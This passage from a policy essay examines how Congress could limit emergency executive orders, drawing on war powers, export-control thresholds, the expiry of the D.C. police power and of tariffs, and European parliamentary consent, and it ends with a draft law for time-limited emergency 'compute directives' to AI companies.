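Numerical limits are harder to reinterpret. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the chip limits rather than argue about what they meant. But a badly chosen number can cover far too much, as in a bill from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 5022, would require Congress to approve exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip counts as advanced if its processing score reaches 2,400, slightly above the H20's, or its performance density reaches 1.6.

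Existing export rules calculate density by dividing the score by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H20's area is about 814, so its density is about 2.9 and the bill would cover it. But a phone chip of 100 square millimeters that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 280, so its density is 2.8. Read literally, the bill would require an act of Congress before anyone could send that phone chip to a Chinese factory. The existing rules avoid this by combining density with a minimum score.

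Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's processing scores more than doubled between the H200 and the B200, so a limit meant for the best chips can soon cover ordinary ones. Limits on training can come to cover too little, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the threshold in President Biden's reporting order.

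Congress could let an agency update the numbers, as an amendment offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would do for the chip export bill. But an administration that wanted to sell more chips could then raise the threshold instead of asking for licenses. Congress could prevent this by letting the agency add chips to the list on its own but requiring a statute to remove them.

An order to an AI company needs no technical threshold, because the trigger can be the delivery of the order itself.

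### Reports that somebody can check

Under the War Powers Resolution, a president can send a short report after 48 hours and then, as Just Security puts it, "go dark" until long after the 60-day limit. The McGovern bill would require a fuller report within seven days unless the fighting had stopped and the president did not expect to resume it. That report would state who the enemy was, the cost so far and what results would show the mission was complete. If Congress authorized the operation, the president would have to report again at least every 30 days. The reports would be unclassified, with a secret annex only where necessary.

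Detailed reports can still be false, so Congress can give someone outside the operation access to the underlying records. In 2006 it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. The audit, published in March 2007, found that the FBI had given Congress numbers that were too low. It also found at least 739 "exigent letters", in which agents asked three phone companies for records immediately. Agents often cited emergencies that did not exist and promised subpoenas that nobody had requested. The FBI stopped using exigent letters that year.

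The exigent letters closely resemble an informal government request to an AI company. The companies that received the letters cooperated, their customers did not know, and Congress learned the extent of the practice because an auditor could read the files.

Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, however, and a president can remove them. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but this requirement had little force in January 2025, when President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without complying. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given notice and fired them again.

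AI inspectors would be better protected at the Government Accountability Office, since it works for Congress and the president cannot fire its head. It would need engineers with security clearances, and Congress would have to keep paying for them. Congress once had technical advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding the office in 1995.

Private ownership of AI gives Congress another way to check a report. Congress could require the company that receives an order to send inspectors its own copy, along with records of what it shut down or handed over. Officials could then not conceal an order by leaving it out of their report. This check was missing during the bombing of Cambodia, when the military controlled both the real records and the false ones.

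### What happens when Congress does nothing

In December 1973, about seven weeks after Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution, a law on self-government for Washington, D.C., gave presidents a power over the city's police. *Emergency control of police*, a section of the Code of the District of Columbia, lets the president demand police services in an emergency, and the mayor must provide them. The power ends after 48 hours unless the president has notified senior members of the relevant committees, and after 30 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution extending it.

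Trump used this power on August 11, 2025. He suggested that declaring a national emergency would let him exceed the 30 days, but the experts consulted by Lazor (2025) of PolitiFact found no such exception in the law. His attorney general issued an order naming an emergency police commissioner. She rescinded it the day the city sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police* (2025). Republicans did not attempt an extension, which would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Lets Trump's DC Takeover End as They Target New Crime Bills* (2025). Trump's control of the police ended on September 10.

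CBS News' *Federal takeover of D.C. police expiring today, although National Guard will remain* reported that residents would probably see little difference on the streets, because National Guard troops and federal officers were staying under other powers.

The replacement tariffs of 2026 followed the same pattern. After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, he imposed a 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. A trade court ruled against the tariff in May, but only three importers got relief, and an appeals court put that relief on hold, according to the consultancy BRG (2026). Eight days before the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to extend the tariff. It expired on July 24, as the law required.

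New tariffs under section 301 of the same act took its place. Fritz (2026), in *The US tariff level barely moves as Section 122 lapses*, calculated that the average US tariff rose from 11.0 to 11.2 percent between July 21 and July 24. The deadline did change how the tariffs worked. Duties that varied by country replaced a nearly uniform charge, and exemptions removed 65 percent of the trade covered by the largest of these duties.

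Trump obeyed both the 30-day and the 150-day deadlines, though in 2026 he also argued his way past the 60-day limit on war. One reason is that each count started with his own dated announcement, so there was no term like "hostilities" to dispute. Another is that he needed the compliance of people who could resist once the deadline passed. The mayor could have stopped taking orders on day 31, and importers could have sued for refunds on day 151. Soldiers cannot safely refuse orders on day 61. An AI company is more like the mayor or the importers, which is a good reason to expect automatic expiry to work better for compute directives than it has for war.

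A joint resolution of approval raises no *Chadha* problem, because both chambers pass it and the president signs it like any other law. It also makes the veto almost irrelevant, since a president has no reason to veto a measure he needs. The table assumes that every member votes and that the vice president breaks a Senate tie in the president's favor.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Votes needed to stop the action |
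|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution of disapproval, after a veto | It continues | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Joint resolution of approval, with a fast track | It ends | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Joint resolution of approval, under ordinary Senate rules | It ends | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

An approval rule might not have stopped the Iran war at day 60. In April, a measure to end the war failed by one vote in the House, and another failed by three votes in the Senate. If the members who opposed those measures had voted to authorize the war, Trump would have won both votes. But he would have needed almost all of them, so Senator Lisa Murkowski and Representative Tom Barrett could have bargained for the limits they wanted. If Congress had authorized only 60 more days, he would have needed both chambers' approval again by the end of June. By then the House had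 voted to end the war, and a refusal by either chamber would have blocked an extension.

### Bills that would require approval

Senators Chris Murphy (Democrat), Mike Lee (Republican) and Bernie Sanders (independent) introduced the National Security Powers Act in 2021. Rep. McGovern's bill is the House counterpart. According to a fact sheet from McGovern's office, both bills cover war, arms sales and national emergencies, and both would require approval from Congress and cut off money for activities without it. Congress has not passed either bill.

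The McGovern bill's war provisions would require the president to get authorization from Congress before sending forces into hostilities, except to repel a sudden attack or respond to a specific and immediate threat of one. Without authorization, defensive operations would have to end after 20 days, with up to 10 more days for a safe withdrawal. Congress could authorize a war for at most two years at a time, and fighting a new enemy would require a new vote.

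The record suggests that 20 days is enough for most emergencies. Just Security examined nearly 40 reports of hostilities in which presidents said they were answering a threat, protecting people or property, or rescuing hostages. Thirty of those operations ended within a day or two. Congress also declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. But a president could claim that the Constitution lets him defend the country for as long as necessary, whatever the statute says.

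The president would have a weaker claim over arms sales and emergency powers, which depend more on authority Congress has granted. For arms sales, the bill would require Congress to approve large deals. A sale to a NATO member, Israel, Japan or one of a few other partners would need approval only if a member of Congress introduced a resolution of approval within 15 days. In an emergency, the president could skip approval only by certifying that the weapons would arrive within 60 days. Giroti (2025) supports this approach in *Made in the U.S.A*, noting that Congress has never blocked a sale by disapproval.

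For national emergencies, the limit would be 30 days. Congress would have to approve both the emergency and each power the president wanted to keep using. If it refused, he could not declare another emergency on substantially the same facts for the rest of his term. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs has also backed a bill with an approval requirement, described in its *Reforming Emergency Powers to Uphold the Balances and Limitations*.

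Krishnamoorthi's chip bill applies the idea much more rigidly. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution "specifically approving" each export to China, and the bill provides no fast track, so 41 senators could block any approval. This would be close to a ban, because Congress passes only a few hundred laws in two years. The bill lets the commerce secretary decide which exports are humanitarian and therefore exempt, so an official could try to use that exemption to send chips to a hospital network. AIP's *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) lists five Democratic cosponsors, no Republican ones and no action after the bill's introduction.

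For chips, the 15-day rule for allies would be a more practical model. The department could license a sale unless a member introduced a resolution of approval, and then the department would have to wait for Congress. Since a single member could hold up every sale this way, Congress might require perhaps 20 signatures on the resolution.

### Germany, Britain and France

Germany has required its parliament's consent to armed deployments abroad since a Constitutional Court ruling of July 1994. Consent should in principle come before deployment, as the German Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr* explains. The deployment law, the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), lets the government act first in urgent cases, and in rescues where a public debate would endanger the people being rescued. The government must then seek approval promptly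 and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

*The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* (Wagner, 2017) reports that by 2017 the Bundestag had voted on deployments more than 140 times and had never refused one. On average, only about 13 percent of members voted no. The votes may be a formality, because in a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority, and its members rarely vote against it. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on deploying troops to Afghanistan to a vote of confidence, so members of his coalition who opposed the mission had to accept it or bring down their own government.

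Wagner's second explanation is that governments ask only for what they expect a broad majority to accept. The Bundestag can only approve or reject a request, as the legal study *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* notes, so the bargaining has to happen beforehand. Wagner cites research by Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald finding that countries with powerful parliaments more often restricted what their troops could do in coalitions. Germany's mandates for Afghanistan, for example, capped the number of troops and kept them mainly in Kabul and the north. This is decent evidence that requiring consent changes what governments propose, though German voters' dislike of war would probably have produced some of the same limits.

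German governments have also tried to avoid asking the Bundestag for consent. In 2003 German crews flew on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war, and the government called the flights routine. An opposition party sued, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag should have voted. The court also held that judges could fully review whether a mission needed consent, which American courts have declined to do for "hostilities". In a later case about a brief evacuation from Libya in 2011, the court ruled that the government need not seek approval for an operation that was already over. Even a strong consent rule therefore gives parliament little control over a mission that ends within days.

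The duty applies even when Germany must defend a NATO ally. *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), by the Bundestag's research staff (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), concludes that the Bundestag could in theory refuse authorization, but that refusing would probably breach the NATO treaty.

Britain relies on a convention, which governments have generally accepted since the 2003 vote on the Iraq war, that the House of Commons should debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In August 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the Commons to support military action in Syria in principle, and it refused by 285 to 272. No law required him to obey, but he did. Two days later, President Obama decided to consult Congress.

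Cameron came back in December 2015 with a narrower plan, which limited airstrikes to the Islamic State and excluded British ground combat troops. He won the vote by 397 to 223. The narrower terms do not explain the whole result, because the attacks in Paris that November had also changed opinion. By then, British pilots serving with allied forces had bombed targets in Syria, and a British drone had killed a British member of the Islamic State there, both without a vote.

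In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined the United States and France in striking Syrian chemical weapons sites while the Commons was in recess. She argued that the operation needed speed and secrecy, and explained it to MPs two days later. She had at most broken a convention, so nobody could sue.

Since 2008, France's constitution has required the government to inform parliament within three days of sending forces to intervene abroad, and to get its approval to continue past four months. For the 2018 strikes, parliament got notice and a debate but no vote, since the operation lasted one night. In 2011, parliament approved extending the Libya mission about a week before the four months ran out. Wagner reports that France exempts special forces, naval missions and interventions under bilateral defense treaties, and that parliament held five votes in 2009 but never more than two a year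 after that.

Members of Congress can oppose a president without bringing down the government. An approval requirement would therefore probably produce more refusals in the United States than in Germany, some of them purely partisan.

### Expiry and routine renewal

An expiry date does little if renewal is automatic. Presidents renew national emergencies by publishing a notice, and both chambers treat the six-monthly review as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. Requiring a vote is better, but the vote can also become routine. The Bundestag voted 18 times on changing or extending the mandate for Germany's part in a single mission in Afghanistan, and it never refused.

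Congress has occasionally used an expiry date to change a program. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records. Congress renewed it several times while most members did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed this in June 2013. When section 215 expired on June 1, 2015, opponents of bulk collection had the advantage because supporters needed a new law. The law Congress passed the next day ended bulk collection. In March 2020 the two sides could not agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed.

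The earlier renewals of section 215 had little effect because members did not know what they were renewing. An AI law should therefore require inspectors to report before each vote on how officials have used the power.

Congress can also make each approval narrower than the last. The Iran war authorization proposed by the Office of Rep. Barrett (2026) would have banned ground troops, required a report every 30 days and expired on July 30, 2026. Trump could have carried out his early July strikes under it, but he would have needed another vote to keep the blockade through August.

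### Cutting off money and going to court

A funding cutoff can take effect automatically. The McGovern bill would bar spending on any military activity without the required authorization, except for pay and benefits. Just Security favors this because the Antideficiency Act makes it illegal for officials to spend money Congress has not provided. In July 2026, Representative John Larson proposed adding a funding limit to the War Powers Resolution (Office of Rep. John Larson, *House Democrat Unveils Bill to Cut Off Funding for Trump's Iran War*, 2026).

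The threat of prosecution is weak, since the Justice Department would have to charge the administration's own officials, and it is not known to have prosecuted anyone under the act. But a funding ban can protect private people in court. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. The department read the ban narrowly and kept prosecuting growers. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use the ban to stop their prosecutions.

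This precedent is useful for AI because prosecuting a grower and halting a training run both cost the government very little. Congress could forbid agencies to spend any money, including staff pay, on enforcing an expired compute directive. A company subject to the directive could then rely on the ban in court.

The McGovern bill would also let either chamber sue in its own name if the president broke the law. Three judges would have to hear the case within 30 days, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. But a majority of that chamber would have to vote to sue, so a president whose party controlled both chambers would be safe from a suit. Germany lets a parliamentary party bring such a case, which is how the dispute over the surveillance flights reached the court. Under *Raines*, Congress probably could not give a minority of its members the same right.

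Companies can sue without a vote in Congress, but a win may help only the company that sued, as the tariff case showed. The statute would have to specify that a ruling against an order frees every company that received the order. It would also have to stop agencies from punishing the company that sued, for example by canceling its contracts.

### A draft law for emergency AI orders

A law on compute directives could combine these designs in six clauses:

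1. **Trigger:** The law covers every compute directive that a federal official issues on grounds of emergency or national security, under any statute. It includes any request that the official expects a company to follow.
2. **Immediate effect:** A company must obey a directive signed by the president as soon as it arrives.
3. **Report:** Within 48 hours the president must send the directive, its legal basis and the evidence for it to named committees. The company must send its own copy to inspectors at the Government Accountability Office. If the president misses the deadline, the directive lapses.
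4. **Expiry:** The directive lapses after 30 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution that names and approves it. Both chambers must vote by day 25, and each approval lasts no more than 180 days.
5. **Single count:** All days under directives based on substantially the same facts count toward the same 30 days.
6. **Enforcement:** After a directive lapses, the company may ignore it. No agency may spend money to enforce it or penalize the company, and a court must hear the company's challenge within 10 days.

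Suppose hackers enter an AI developer's network on March 1, 2027, and the president orders the company to disconnect a data center and stop training its new model. The company complies that day. The president's report is due on March 3 and the votes by March 26. If either chamber votes no, the company can resume training on March 31. By then, its rivals' time horizons would have grown by about 20 percent at METR's estimated rate, so a mistaken order would set the company back but probably not ruin it.

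The president's lawyers could then try methods that earlier administrations have used.

| Evasion | Earlier example | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the trigger unclear | "Consistent with" reports since 1975 | Fails, because delivery of the order starts the count |
| Define the action out of the law | Libya, 2011 | Harder, because danger to Americans is irrelevant |
| Send no report | El Salvador, 1981 | The order lapses after 48 hours |
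| Infer approval from a spending bill | Kosovo, 1999 | Fails unless the bill names and approves the order |
| Start a new count | Iran, 2026 | Depends on whether the facts are really new |
| Stop the calendar in the House | Tariffs, 2025 | Backfires, because delay ends the order |
| Switch to another power | Washington and tariffs, 2025–26 | Covered if the new order is also a compute directive |
| Ask privately | Cryptography research, 2026 | Works if the company stays silent |

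New facts would cause the most litigation. A second break-in by the same hackers in April should count toward the original 30 days, while an attack by another country in October probably should not. A judge would have to decide the cases in between, but the company would have standing to sue and a financial reason to do so.

Private requests are harder to deal with. The draft requires the company to report them, and Congress could fine a company that hid one. Inspectors could also question employees and look for unexplained shutdowns. But a company that agreed with the request and wanted government contracts might hide it anyway. The president could also pressure a company without mentioning the model, for example by delaying a permit for a data center.

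The draft could also do harm even if it worked as intended. If the hackers were still in the network on day 30 and Congress was deadlocked, the company could legally reconnect the data center. The guaranteed vote makes this less likely because 41 senators could not block it, but a majority in either chamber could still vote no. Congress could let a court extend an order for 10 days if the government proved that the danger continued. Longer extensions would gradually return the decision to officials and judges.

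Automatic expiry would not help with a decision that nobody can undo, such as letting a company publish a dangerous model's weights. Congress would have to require approval before the release.
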